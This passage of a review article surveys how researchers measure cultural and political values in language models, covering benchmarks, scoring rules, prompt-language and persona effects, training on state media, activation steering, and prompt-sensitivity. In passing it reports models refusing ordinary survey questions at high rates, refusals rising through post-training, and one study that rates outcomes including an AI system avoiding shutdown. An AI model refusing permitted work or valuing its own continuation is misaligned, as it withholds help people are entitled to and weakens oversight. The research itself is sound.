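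Rahman and Salam (2025) built *CCD-Bench* from CDEval's questions, dropping about a quarter of them, mostly because they were factual or had only two possible answers. For each of the remaining 2,182 dilemmas, OpenAI's o3 model wrote ten one-sentence answers. Each answer represents one of the ten cultural regions in GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies, but doesn't name the region. Six reviewers then checked that people in the region would find each answer reasonable and that it differed from the other nine. Six people are unlikely to know all 62 societies first-hand, so the authenticity of the answers still depends heavily on o3.

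*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) collects 699 statements that governments, campaign groups, political parties and news agencies in eight countries had already published. The statements are in German, Italian, French, Turkish and English, and each takes a position on immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare or surrogacy. One German example calls accessibility "a quality standard for a modern country". Researchers with a native or near-native command of each language chose the statements, so the wording is authentic, but the selection reflects the interests of a small academic team.

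Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, involved the community more directly. Their set, CAB-Igbo, has 296 questions about family, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette among the Igbo of southern Nigeria. Native speakers reviewed every question, and the team revised or removed any that the reviewers could not agree on. This produces a clear answer key but may remove subjects Igbo people disagree about. As an example of what can go wrong without such a review, Uzor and colleagues cite an earlier question set, BLEnD, which asks about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving.

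Researchers who translate a question set must also choose between keeping the questions identical in every language and making them sound natural. Wang and colleagues used Google Translate for the Chinese and German versions of CDEval, and acknowledge that translation errors may have affected the scores. Rahman and Salam used only English, which they say may favour Anglo-American values. The CAB-Igbo team wrote parallel English and Igbo versions and had native speakers check them, but a linguist later found minor phrasing problems in the Igbo instructions.

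CIVICS avoids translation when collecting statements, but this makes its languages hard to compare. For example, the surrogacy statements are all in Italian or English, and every statement in Canadian French is about LGBTQI rights. Pistilli and colleagues therefore also tested English translations of the non-English statements. Five chat models refused to answer 77 times when given English translations of the German statements, but 29 times when given the originals. The statements had the same content, so the difference must come from the language or the translation.

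### Two options, ten options or a ranking

CDEval presents each question in six ways to reduce the effect of habits such as always choosing option A. A model has to pick a letter, repeat the option it prefers, or say yes or no to whether it prefers one option over the other, and the researchers use each of these formats with the options in both orders. The result for one question is

pole share = Σₜ *w*ₜ × (*k*ₜ / *R*)

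where *R* is the number of times the researchers run each version, *k*ₜ is how often the model picks the option for the counted end of the dimension in version *t*, and *w*ₜ is that version's weight. The researchers then average the results over all questions on a dimension.

The weights add up to one, and a format gets more weight if swapping the options rarely changes the model's choice. The researchers calculate the weights separately for each model, so two models can end up with very different tests. For Alibaba's Qwen-7B, choosing a letter had 99.9% of the weight, but for Baichuan-13B, another Chinese model, repeating the option had 99.5%. Any difference between their scores could come partly from the difference in format.

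Most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested in late 2023 leaned towards equality over hierarchy and cooperation over competition, and towards long-term planning and indulgence. GPT-4 chose the more hierarchical option 24% of the time and the long-term one 77% of the time. Its answers also varied with the topic. On uncertainty avoidance, it chose the more cautious option 40% of the time overall, but 27% of the time on family questions and 59% on wellness questions. The overall figure therefore depends on which topics the set includes and how much each one counts.

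CCD-Bench offers ten answers to each question, one for each cultural region, because two can't represent the variety of the world's cultures. Each region's answer appears about equally often in each position, and a model with no preference would choose each region 10% of the time. All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often. Its share averaged 20.2%, ranging from 16.1% for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models chose the Eastern European and Middle Eastern answers least often, at 5.6% and 5.8%.

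Rahman and Salam describe this as a Western-centred worldview. The Nordic result and Germanic Europe's second place (12.4%) fit that description, but the models chose the Sub-Saharan African answers (11.5%) slightly more often than the Anglo ones (11.3%). The models' stated reasons also don't fit well with a simple preference for Nordic values, since the models mentioned loyalty to family or group in 38% of cases and gender equality in less than 6%. Another possible explanation is that o3 wrote Nordic answers that sound more like a chatbot's usual advice. Researchers could test this by having people from each region write the answers, then checking whether the models still prefer the Nordic ones.

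A multiple-choice answer shows which option a model puts first, but not how it orders all its priorities. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that order with a Q-sort, a psychological method in which people sort statements against one another. They asked 35 people from 22 countries to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column had a fixed number of places, with eight at each end and 28 in the middle, so nobody could rate everything as important. Twelve models ranked the same statements from first to last, and software divided each ranking into the same nine columns. The researchers ran each model ten times at each of two temperatures.

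The people's answers fell into three broad viewpoints, which Zheng and colleagues named "empathic protection", "civic decency" and "liberty and accountability". They then compared each model's average ranking with the viewpoint it matched best. The correlation was typically 0.14 and never higher than 0.33, so no model's priorities closely matched any of the three. The comparison doesn't show which culture a model favours, because the 35 people came from a mixture of countries.

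Their main measure is harder to interpret. It compares how statements relate to one another across the human viewpoints with how they relate across a model's repeated rankings. It therefore compares disagreements between people with differences between runs of the same program. The measure can't be calculated when a model gives the same ranking every time, which happened with two Qwen models even at a temperature of 0.7. These models may have very firm priorities, or they may have followed a shortcut such as copying the order of the list.

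Ranking 140 statements at once may also be too hard to give dependable results. At a temperature of zero, GPT-5.1's repeated rankings had an average correlation of only about 0.47 with each other. In a small check with a reworded prompt, its average rankings under the two wordings had a correlation of 0.10.

### Scoring agreement

Pistilli and colleagues scored agreement with the CIVICS statements in two ways. For seven models without post-training, they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. They used three positive questions, such as "Do you agree with the following statement", and three negative ones, such as "Do you disagree with the following statement". A model counted as agreeing if it mostly favoured "Yes" on the positive questions and "No" on the negative ones. A model that says yes to everything would be rated neutral, which is better than counting it as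 agreeing. But neutral was the most common rating, and it could mean either a balanced view or a tendency to say yes.

For the five chat models, the researchers asked whether each statement was true and let the models explain their answers. Cohere's Command-R, one of the five, then rated each answer from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement) or labelled it a refusal. Asking whether a statement is true invites a model to check facts instead of expressing a value. Command-R called the German statement about accessibility false on the grounds that a country's level of modernisation also depends on factors such as infrastructure and healthcare. The same answer described accessibility as important, so it does not indicate opposition to disability rights. Similarly, models disagreed about a statement on the legal parents of a surrogate's child because they assumed the laws of different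 countries.

CAB-Igbo relied on a human grader. An Igbo linguist scored 1,415 open-ended answers from eight models, giving 0 to 2 points for each of four qualities:

- epistemic fidelity, or whether the answer is culturally accurate
- representational richness, or how much depth and detail it has
- linguistic quality, or whether the language is fluent and correct
- pragmatic proficiency, or whether it suits the situation.

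For each answer, the linguist's scores for accuracy and richness were identical. Uzor and colleagues argue that this makes sense because detail built on a mistake isn't real depth. But it means the scale measured only three separate things and counted cultural knowledge twice.

Gemini 2.0 Flash also graded the other seven models' answers. It agreed closely with the linguist on language quality, but its average score for accuracy was 0.57, while the linguist's was 0.05. Another Igbo speaker might have given higher scores than the linguist, but probably not ten times higher. This is a reason to be careful with any question set that relies on one model to judge another's cultural content, at least until people have checked a sample of the ratings.

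### Counting refusals

The five chat models refused to answer CIVICS questions 351 times. Qwen gave 257 of these refusals, about one in five of its answers, while Command-R refused only eight times. LGBTQI rights drew the most refusals (110), partly because CIVICS has many statements on the subject. The refusal rate was between 5% and 6% for every topic except surrogacy, where it was under 2%. A refusal does not always mean that a model treats the subject as sensitive. In English, Qwen's most common explanation for refusing was that it did not have access to real-time information.

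Missing answers can also have a technical cause. In CAB-Igbo's multiple-choice test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B often used up its output limit on reasoning before it gave an answer. The researchers counted its blank responses, 60.5% of the total, as wrong. When it did answer, it was right 97% of the time. The larger GPT-OSS 120B had the same problem, but the researchers were able to ask it the 5,640 affected questions again with a higher limit, and it chose a valid option every time.

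Counting a blank as wrong is at least a clear rule when a question has a correct answer. A question about values has none, so the researcher has to decide what a refusal means. Here is an invented item of the kind used in CDEval:

> Leila, 18, has been offered a place to study music. Her parents want her to study pharmacy. What should she do?
>
> Option 1: Study music, because it is her life and her career.
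>
> Option 2: Study pharmacy, because the decision affects the whole family.

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten questions like this one. The model picks the individualist option six times and the family-centred option three times, and refuses once. The table shows the model's pole share for individualism under three rules. It also includes a second case, in which a model refuses 20 of 100 questions, about the rate at which Qwen refused in CIVICS.

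| Treatment of refusals | 6 individualist, 3 family-centred, 1 refusal | 50 individualist, 30 family-centred, 20 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 6/9 = 0.67 | 50/80 = 0.63 |
| Count each as half | 6.5/10 = 0.65 | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| Count each as not choosing the individualist option | 6/10 = 0.60 | 50/100 = 0.50 |

In the second case, the same answers make the model look either clearly individualist or perfectly balanced, depending on how refusals are scored. Wang and colleagues counted neutral and unclear answers as half, which pulls a score towards the middle, but they say such answers were too rare to matter. CCD-Bench's totals include only valid choices, and just 117 out of about 37,000 were missing. If refusals are common, reporting the refusal rate separately and giving the range of possible scores would be more informative. In the second case, the pole share would range from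 0.50, if every refusal is counted as family-centred, to 0.70, if every one is counted as individualist.

### Tests with correct answers

Some well-known cultural question sets, such as CulturalBench, test what models know about different cultures rather than their values. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released CulturalBench in 2024. Its first version had 1,227 human-written questions covering 45 regions and 17 topics, according to Rahman and Salam. Each question has a correct answer, so a higher score is better, whereas in CDEval or CCD-Bench a higher score for one option only means that the model chose it more often.

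CAB-Igbo is also a knowledge test, and its results show that even knowledge is hard to measure with multiple-choice questions alone. On the 59 questions that the researchers used both as multiple choice and for written explanations, GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87% of the time, but a linguist rated only 2.3% of its explanations as fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2% and 26%. Most of the eight models were old or small when the study appeared in 2026, so stronger models may explain Igbo customs better.

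But even a model that answered every question correctly might not favour Igbo values in its advice. One question in CAB-Igbo asks about a proverb that teaches people to share resources first through the extended family and then within the nuclear family. A wrong option says that everyone should get an equal individual share, regardless of family hierarchy. A model that rejects this option can identify the proverb's meaning, but it may still recommend equal shares when a user who hasn't mentioned any culture asks how to divide an inheritance.

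A model needs information about Igbo family life to give advice based on it, but a high score on CulturalBench can't show what the model will recommend when nobody names a culture. A developer could train a model to answer more questions about local customs correctly without changing what it would recommend that Leila study.

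## Experiments that change the language, the role or the training

To find out why models' answers lean towards the values of some societies, researchers change one thing, such as the language of the question or the text a model is trained on, and check whether the answers change. Most experiments change only the prompt, because that is cheap. These experiments show what affects the answers, but finding out where the lean came from requires changing the training, which few research groups can afford to do with a large model.

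### The language of the question and the country it names

A model might give users in Beijing and Boston different advice because they write in different languages or mention where they live. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tests both possibilities with 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey. The researchers translated the questions from English into ten other languages and had native speakers correct the translations. They then gave every version to ten models, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular culture's perspective, and collected 332,640 answers.

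Switching the language and naming the culture both moved the answers somewhat towards those of people in the relevant country, but naming the culture had a larger effect. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. Neither change removed the models' bias towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Because Japan is among these countries, calling the bias "Western" is slightly inaccurate. The models also gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on a few, such as social tolerance, so they may resemble some countries partly because those countries' averages lie near the middle of the scales.

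Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, ran a similar experiment with only two countries, the United States and China. They put Hofstede's 24 questions to four OpenAI models and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in English and in Chinese, and repeated the questionnaire 20 times under each condition. For each model and country, they added up the gaps between the two sets of scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. They called a total of 90 or less a strong match and one between 90 and 120 a soft match. The table shows the average total for the six models.

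| Prompt | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 109.1 | 225.0 |
| Chinese, no country named | 144.6 | 190.9 |
| English, told to answer as someone from that country | 113.7 | 158.0 |
| Chinese, told to answer as someone from that country | 142.5 | 176.5 |

Switching from English to Chinese brought the models about 34 points closer to China, and naming China in an English prompt brought them 67 points closer. Adding the Chinese language to the Chinese role made the match worse, and it did not help in *LLMs and Cultural Values* either. Even the best of these averages is well outside the range for a soft match.

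The distances are rough. Luther and Brown chose the constants in Hofstede's formulas, one for each dimension, to fit the models' results into a range from 0 to 100. Other constants would move every model relative to both countries. They also set the temperature to 2 to imitate the variety of a human population, but a temperature that high tends to pull average answers towards the middle of a scale.

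*LLMs and Cultural Values* cites an earlier suggestion that models learn about other cultures largely through English, which could explain why English works better for describing China. If they do, an English prompt would give better access to that knowledge, but much of it would be an outsider's view and might include stereotypes. A simpler explanation is that many models follow instructions better in English.

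Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, found the same difficulty in the Middle East and North Africa. They compared 26 models with survey answers from 16 countries and gave each model answer an accuracy score between 0 and 1 for how close it was to the country's average. Asking in Arabic, Persian or Turkish instead of English lowered this score by 0.05 on average. Nearly every model did worse, including those built specially for Arabic. In Arabic, the models also gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English, although the survey answers differ between these countries.

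The way models represent the prompt may be part of the reason. Zahraei and colleagues examined three versions of openly available models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate signals. They found signals that reliably marked Arabic text whichever country the prompt named, but only weak signals for individual countries. This could explain why Iraq and Sudan get nearly identical answers. It doesn't explain the lower accuracy in Persian and Turkish, each of which represents only one country in the study. The researchers say they cannot separate poor cultural understanding from poor command of the language.

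### Do Chinese-made models lean Chinese?

On general values, models do not seem to match the country where they were developed. In Luther and Brown's study, both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China under every condition, including when the prompt was in Chinese and told them to answer as someone from China. DeepSeek-V3 was the closest of all six models to the United States (68.5 points away) when the prompt was in English and named no country. The only strong match with China came from an American model, GPT-4.1, which was 89.25 points away when the questions were in Chinese. GPT-4 was closer to China (127.75) than to the United States (191.75) even in English.

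Another experiment appears at first to contradict this. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) describes work by Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang, who gave OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese company Baidu's ERNIE psychological measures in English and Chinese and collected 100 answers per measure in each language. One part tested how far the models put group goals above individual ones. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose between diagrams of overlapping circles to represent relationships with family or colleagues. Both models favoured the group more in Chinese than in English. In Chinese they were also more likely to attribute a person's behaviour to the situation rather than to personality, a habit psychologists associate with East Asian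 cultures.

The shift also affected GPT's advice on which of two slogans an insurance company should use, one about "your future" and one about "your family's future". GPT favoured the individual slogan when asked in English and the family slogan when asked in Chinese. Telling the models in English to take the role of a Chinese person had much the same effect as asking in Chinese.

The two studies are compatible because Lu and colleagues compared each model with itself in another language, while Luther and Brown compared models with countries. For example, if Americans averaged 90 on a scale of independence and Chinese people averaged 20, a model that scored 85 in English and 70 in Chinese would move towards China but remain much closer to the United States. The results from ERNIE and GPT therefore show that language matters for models from both countries, but they don't show that either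 model ends up with typically Chinese values.

Political questions are a separate matter, because Chinese law restricts the political content that companies' models may produce. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. He counted an answer as leaning pro-China if it agreed with official positions, presented the government favourably by Western liberal standards, or sided with government authority. The Chinese models varied, and some gave answers critical of the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and described the evidence as extensive. Whether a model's answers criticise or support the Chinese government would not reveal much about its views on obedience or family duty.

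### Giving the model a job or a task

Users often give a model a job title, such as "experienced accountant", without mentioning a country. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects a model's place on the Inglehart–Welzel map. They reused Tao and colleagues' ten questions and calculations but replaced the nationality with one of 234 occupations, as in "You are an average human being working as an accountant". They tested five openly available models from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

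The occupation moved the answers in fairly predictable directions. Designers, counsellors and education researchers scored high on self-expression. Auditors, insurers and security analysts were more secular and less self-expressive, while pastors were much more traditional. Police officers, judges and military officers were nearer the centre of the map. Yet most occupations stayed on the self-expression side, close to Protestant Europe, and even the more extreme ones were far from the averages for African-Islamic or South Asian countries. Most of the world's teachers and nurses live outside Europe, so a model that answered as an average member of either profession should not be placed close to Protestant Europe.

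These results describe the models' associations with jobs, not the values of people who do them. Eren and colleagues had no survey of real accountants or pastors for comparison, and they used ChatGPT to draw up the list of occupations. The map's regional labels can also mislead. Auditors came out nearest to the Confucian countries because their answers combined secular values with moderate self-expression, which doesn't mean that the models imagined a Chinese auditor.

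Users are more likely to give a model a writing task than a job title. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task alone can change a model's preferences. They gave five models the same paired choices in five deployment contexts: a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post, a video blog script and a neutral version with only the question. In the first four, a line before the question stated the task, and a line after it told the model to reason within that task before choosing A or B. The models made more than 1.2 million choices in all.

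In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Two have factual answers (which country is more democratic, and which has the higher life expectancy), and the other four are matters of taste, such as which country has "cooler people" or "a more interesting culture". For every trait and every pair of contexts, the researchers tested whether the model's choices differed by more than chance would explain, and found that they did in 37% of cases.

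For comparison, Trhlik and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B while changing only the wording of the prompt or the temperature. Rewording produced a significant difference in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%) and temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). About 5% would appear significant by chance at the threshold they used, so temperature had no detectable effect. Changing the context had an effect in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). A model can therefore pass the usual stability checks and still answer differently when given a real task.

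On matters of taste, the average gap between a model's rankings of richer "Global North" countries and poorer "Global South" ones moved by 1.9 places between contexts. Compared with their own averages, all five models favoured the North more in the neutral version and the South more in the video script. Most value surveys of models use something like the neutral version, so if answers to value questions shift in the same way, these surveys may make models look more Northern than they are in other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the United States, Mistral Small 4 from France and Qwen3 from China all leaned towards the South on matters of taste, so country of origin was again a poor guide.

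The second experiment used 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death in a particular region, receiving a million dollars, saving 100 elephants or stopping an AI system's shutdown. Trhlik and colleagues had the models choose between pairs of outcomes and used the choices to estimate a utility for each outcome. Outcomes that a model prefers more often have higher utilities, and "no change" is set at zero. Dividing one utility by another gives an exchange rate. If preventing a death has a utility of 4 and receiving a million dollars has a utility of 2, preventing the death counts as much as two of the payments.

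The order of the outcomes was nearly the same in all five contexts (the average correlation was 0.96), but the exchange rates between them varied. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and human life nearly doubled. Some pairs changed far more, but this can happen when an outcome's utility is close to zero, because dividing by a very small number exaggerates any change.

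Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish a shift in the model's preferences from a shift in what it expects the user to want. A person who writes a newspaper article and then a Reddit post will also choose different arguments for different readers, not necessarily because their preferences have changed. The experiment also used only English prompts, and favouring certain countries is not the same as sharing their values. Still, asking a model to write a school essay is a better way to find out which values it will express in one.

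### Changing what a model learns

Researchers who can't train a large model can compare models that companies trained in different ways. In *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*, Kim and Baek (2024) did this with openly available models and 209 questions from the World Values Survey. They converted each answer to a score between −1 and 1, averaged the scores, and correlated each model's averages with those of people in 55 countries.

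Kim and Baek found that most models matched Western countries best. Yi, which was trained on large amounts of both Chinese and English text, matched non-Western countries better than the others did. Llama 3, whose training text included more than 30 languages, matched Asian countries better than Llama 2 did. Kim and Baek conclude that multilingual text reduces the Western bias. But Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion, so the improvement could come from the amount of text rather than the languages. Their prompts also named the country, so the scores mainly reflect knowledge of that country rather than the models' default values.

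Larger models and post-trained models generally did better. Santurkar and colleagues found the opposite for one of OpenAI's post-trained models, perhaps partly because their measure penalises a model for putting almost all its probability on one option. Kim and Baek used a correlation, which is high as long as a model's average answers rise and fall with people's across questions.

Comparing successive versions of one model is more informative than comparing different models. The developers of OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 have published versions from several stages of post-training. In the earliest stage, the model imitates example answers. It then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from tasks that a program can mark automatically. To study refusals, Zahraei and colleagues asked each version 29 sensitive questions on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious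 tolerance.

The largest OLMo model refused 9.3% of these questions after the first training stage, 18.6% after the second and 35.7% after the third. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 0.60 to 0.67 over the same stages. Later training therefore made the model refuse more often, with no sign that it reduced the model's knowledge of the region.

Zahraei and colleagues claim that, across their models, the answers withheld are more accurate than the answers given. When a model refused to answer, the researchers calculated an answer from the probabilities it had assigned to the options at the start of its reply. These answers had an average accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave without refusing. The pattern held for 19 of 23 post-trained models.

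The difference is small, and it comes from comparing different questions. Models refused questions about homosexuality most often, and the opinions of people in a country may be easier to predict on that subject than on gender equality, where models usually answered and were often wrong. The gap in average accuracy also disappeared when the researchers used a broader set of 222 sensitive questions. There is good evidence that post-training can hide knowledge that a model still has, but weaker evidence that the hidden answers are generally the more accurate ones.

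Refusals also varied by country. Of the 16 populations, the models were most accurate about Palestinians but refused questions about them most often.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on training text. The researchers first checked whether text from China's state-controlled media reaches the collections that developers use. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training, 3.1 million documents shared long passages with articles that the government had scripted or promoted. These made up only 1.64% of the total, but were about 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Most of the copies were not on known government or news sites, so developers could not remove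 them just by blocking those sites.

The researchers then trained Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained little Chinese, on additional Chinese documents. One version was trained on government-scripted news articles, a second on other state-controlled news covering the same topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All received the same kind of English post-training. The researchers asked each version in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions, and checked whether its answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's.

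All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. For example, the original model and the version trained on web pages answered yes to "Is China an autocracy?", while the version trained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy. The effect also carried over to other languages, most strongly to those whose writing shares characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

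Because the versions differed only in their additional text, this experiment can separate the effect of scripted news from that of Chinese text in general. It doesn't measure how much the same material affects commercial models, whose training is secret, so Waight and colleagues compared those models' answers in different languages. Nine raters who did not know which answer was which judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answers about China more favourable than its English ones 75.3% of the time. On questions that were not about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Across 37 other countries, commercial models tended to describe a government more favourably in its own country's language when that country's press was less free. Newer models show the same pattern. In a 2026 comparison of nine models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese.

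### Pushing a model along a value axis

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) used activation steering, which alters the numbers inside a model while it calculates an answer. They did not change the training, and in their basic experiment they did not change the prompt either. They used three small open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 4B) and the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

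1. They turned the map's ten survey items into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law, using half to develop the method and half to test it. One dilemma asks whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones.
2. They read the scores that the model gives to the letters A and B just before it answers, and converted them into a probability for the secular or self-expressive option: *P* = e^*z*₊ / (e^*z*₊ + e^*z*₋). Here *z*₊ is the score for that option and *z*₋ the score for the other. If the first is one point higher, *P* is about 0.73.
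3. They gave the model each situation twice, once with each option, and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each stage of the calculation. Subtracting one list from the other and averaging over many dilemmas gives a direction, **v**, that stands for one axis.
4. They added a multiple of this direction to the model's activity, **h**′ = **h** + α**v**, and asked the test dilemmas again. A positive α pushes the model towards secular or self-expression values, and a negative α pushes it the other way.

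The method worked in both directions, up to a limit beyond which a harder push had no further effect. But a push along one axis also moved the model along the other. Dang and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

*E* = |movement along the other axis| / |movement along the intended axis|

A value of 0 would mean perfect control. The three models scored between 0.72 and 0.81, so for every unit they moved along the intended axis, they also moved about three quarters of a unit along the other.

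One explanation is that the two sets of values go together in the text that models learn from, as they do in real societies. Across countries, positions on the two axes have a correlation of 0.474, so a country that is one standard deviation higher on one axis is on average about half a standard deviation higher on the other. The models' ratios use different units but suggest a tighter link, so this explanation may be incomplete.

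The dilemmas themselves may add to the link. Replacing religious holidays with elective ones makes a workplace more secular, but it also gives each employee more choice, which counts as self-expression. A direction calculated from such examples would contain some of both. Dang and colleagues also surveyed 65 people in Vietnam to check whether their answers to the original questions matched their choices in the dilemmas, and found a significant association for only six of the ten items.

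Combining the push with a description of a country brought the models closer to that country's position than either method did alone. However, the fullest description put the country's average survey answers into words, so it gave the model much of the position it was meant to match. The push could also lower accuracy on a general knowledge test, in the worst case from 60.8% to 53.0% for Gemma.

### What could produce the lean

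Steering can change a model's position on the map without new training, but it doesn't show how the model came to its original position. Given DeepSeek's results, the developer's country explains little of that position by itself. But *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a company's location influences the choice of training text, the languages a model supports and the rules for moderating its answers. YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, so Russian text may affect it more than it affects Claude, which supports all the languages of the United Nations. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* adds that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict sensitive content. If a Chinese model praises the government, an outsider usually can't tell whether the cause is its training text, its post-training or a rule that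 the company had to follow.

Training text is the best-supported cause, but the strongest evidence concerns political answers. None of these studies tested in the same way whether training text changes answers about values such as obedience or religious faith. A direct test would continue training one copy of a model on text from, say, Sweden and another copy on similar kinds of text from Pakistan, give both the same post-training, and then ask them the same value questions in the same language. If each copy's answers moved towards those of people in the country its text came from, the text would be the cause. If both copies gave answers close to Swedish ones, the likely cause would be the post-training or the text that the original model had already learned from.

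The contribution of post-training is harder to judge. Zahraei and colleagues measured how it changed refusals and accuracy for one region, but not whether each stage moved a model towards self-expression or secular values. A researcher could test that with modest resources by placing each published version of OLMo on the cultural map. The earliest versions might answer survey questions badly because they have had little training in following instructions, so the researcher would also need to check that any movement was not just the result of better answering of multiple-choice questions.

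## Whether the answers stay the same when the question is asked differently

A model's answers might reasonably change when a researcher switches the language, names a country or trains the model on different text. They should not change when the researcher reverses the order of the options or asks for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". A test is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when someone repeats or rewords it. Reliability does not guarantee that a test measures the right thing, but an unreliable test cannot support conclusions about a model's values, because a slightly different version might have led to different conclusions.

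### Early warnings

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". People choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the quiz places them on an economic and a social axis. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found twelve studies that had given this quiz to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick an option, and only three checked whether the results stayed the same when the test was changed in some way, not just repeated.

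Röttger and colleagues first removed the instruction to pick an option. Three of the four GPT models they tested then gave no valid answer to any statement, and even the most compliant of the ten models, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one only about three quarters of the time. Of 100 invalid answers the researchers read, most included a remark that an AI has no personal opinions, and 63 set out arguments for both sides, but only six were refusals. The researchers then pressed the models increasingly hard to choose, ending with a claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models still almost never picked an option. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction to choose but stopped complying once threats were added. The way a researcher forces an answer therefore affects which models get a score at all.

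The researchers also tried ten versions of the opening question on the two models that answered most often, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, with the temperature at zero. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so for 14. Changing the wording could move either model further across the chart than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, as the quiz's website placed them in 2020. Yet both models stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter under all ten wordings.

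When the models wrote short opinion pieces instead of picking an option, GPT-3.5 reversed its usual answer on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. Because the statements covered such varied subjects, this one-way shift looks more like an effect of the format than a change of opinion.

The order of the options can cause even more basic problems. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks people about their sex, income, health insurance and similar facts. They shuffled the options and measured how often each model favoured the letter A:

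A-bias = *P*(A) − 1/*k*

Here *P*(A) is the average probability of the letter A over the different orders, and *k* is the number of options. A model with no preference for the letter scores 0, and one that always picks A on a two-option question scores 0.5. Every model had a substantial bias, and the small models had the strongest. Swapping the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women.

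The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the different orders to cancel out this bias. Models without post-training ended up with nearly even probabilities for all the options, whatever the question. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were still closer to an even split than to the real figures on 19 of the 25 questions. An even split may be a sensible answer from a program that has no sex or income. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that, in the opinion polls Santurkar, Durmus and their colleagues had used, models seemed to resemble whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. In the American polls, low earners' answers were closer to an even split than those of other income groups, which could explain why OpenAI's untuned ada model had appeared to resemble low earners.

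### Wording, layout and option order in newer tests

Many of these models were small or are now old, but newer ones have similar problems. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models World Values Survey questions in more than 167,000 simulated interviews, changing the wording and answer options in ten ways. All nine favoured the last option, though to different degrees. Larger models generally gave more consistent answers, but every model remained sensitive to paraphrasing and to several changes at once.

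Models differ in which options they favour, so a preference for the last option is compatible with the earlier preference for A. Didenko and colleagues cite *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024), which tested two models on 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the letters. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 favoured C (32.3%). Removing the letters greatly reduced the bias, so much of it came from the labels rather than the order of the options. No single correction will work for every model. The usual remedy is to ask each question with the options in several orders and average the results.

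In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of several kinds of prompt change on four families of models. They used factual questions and questions about values and opinions, including some from the World Values Survey. For each question and kind of change, they calculated the share of versions that produced the model's most common answer, so a score of 1 means the answer never changed.

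| What changed | Factual questions | Value and opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 0.873 | 0.743 |
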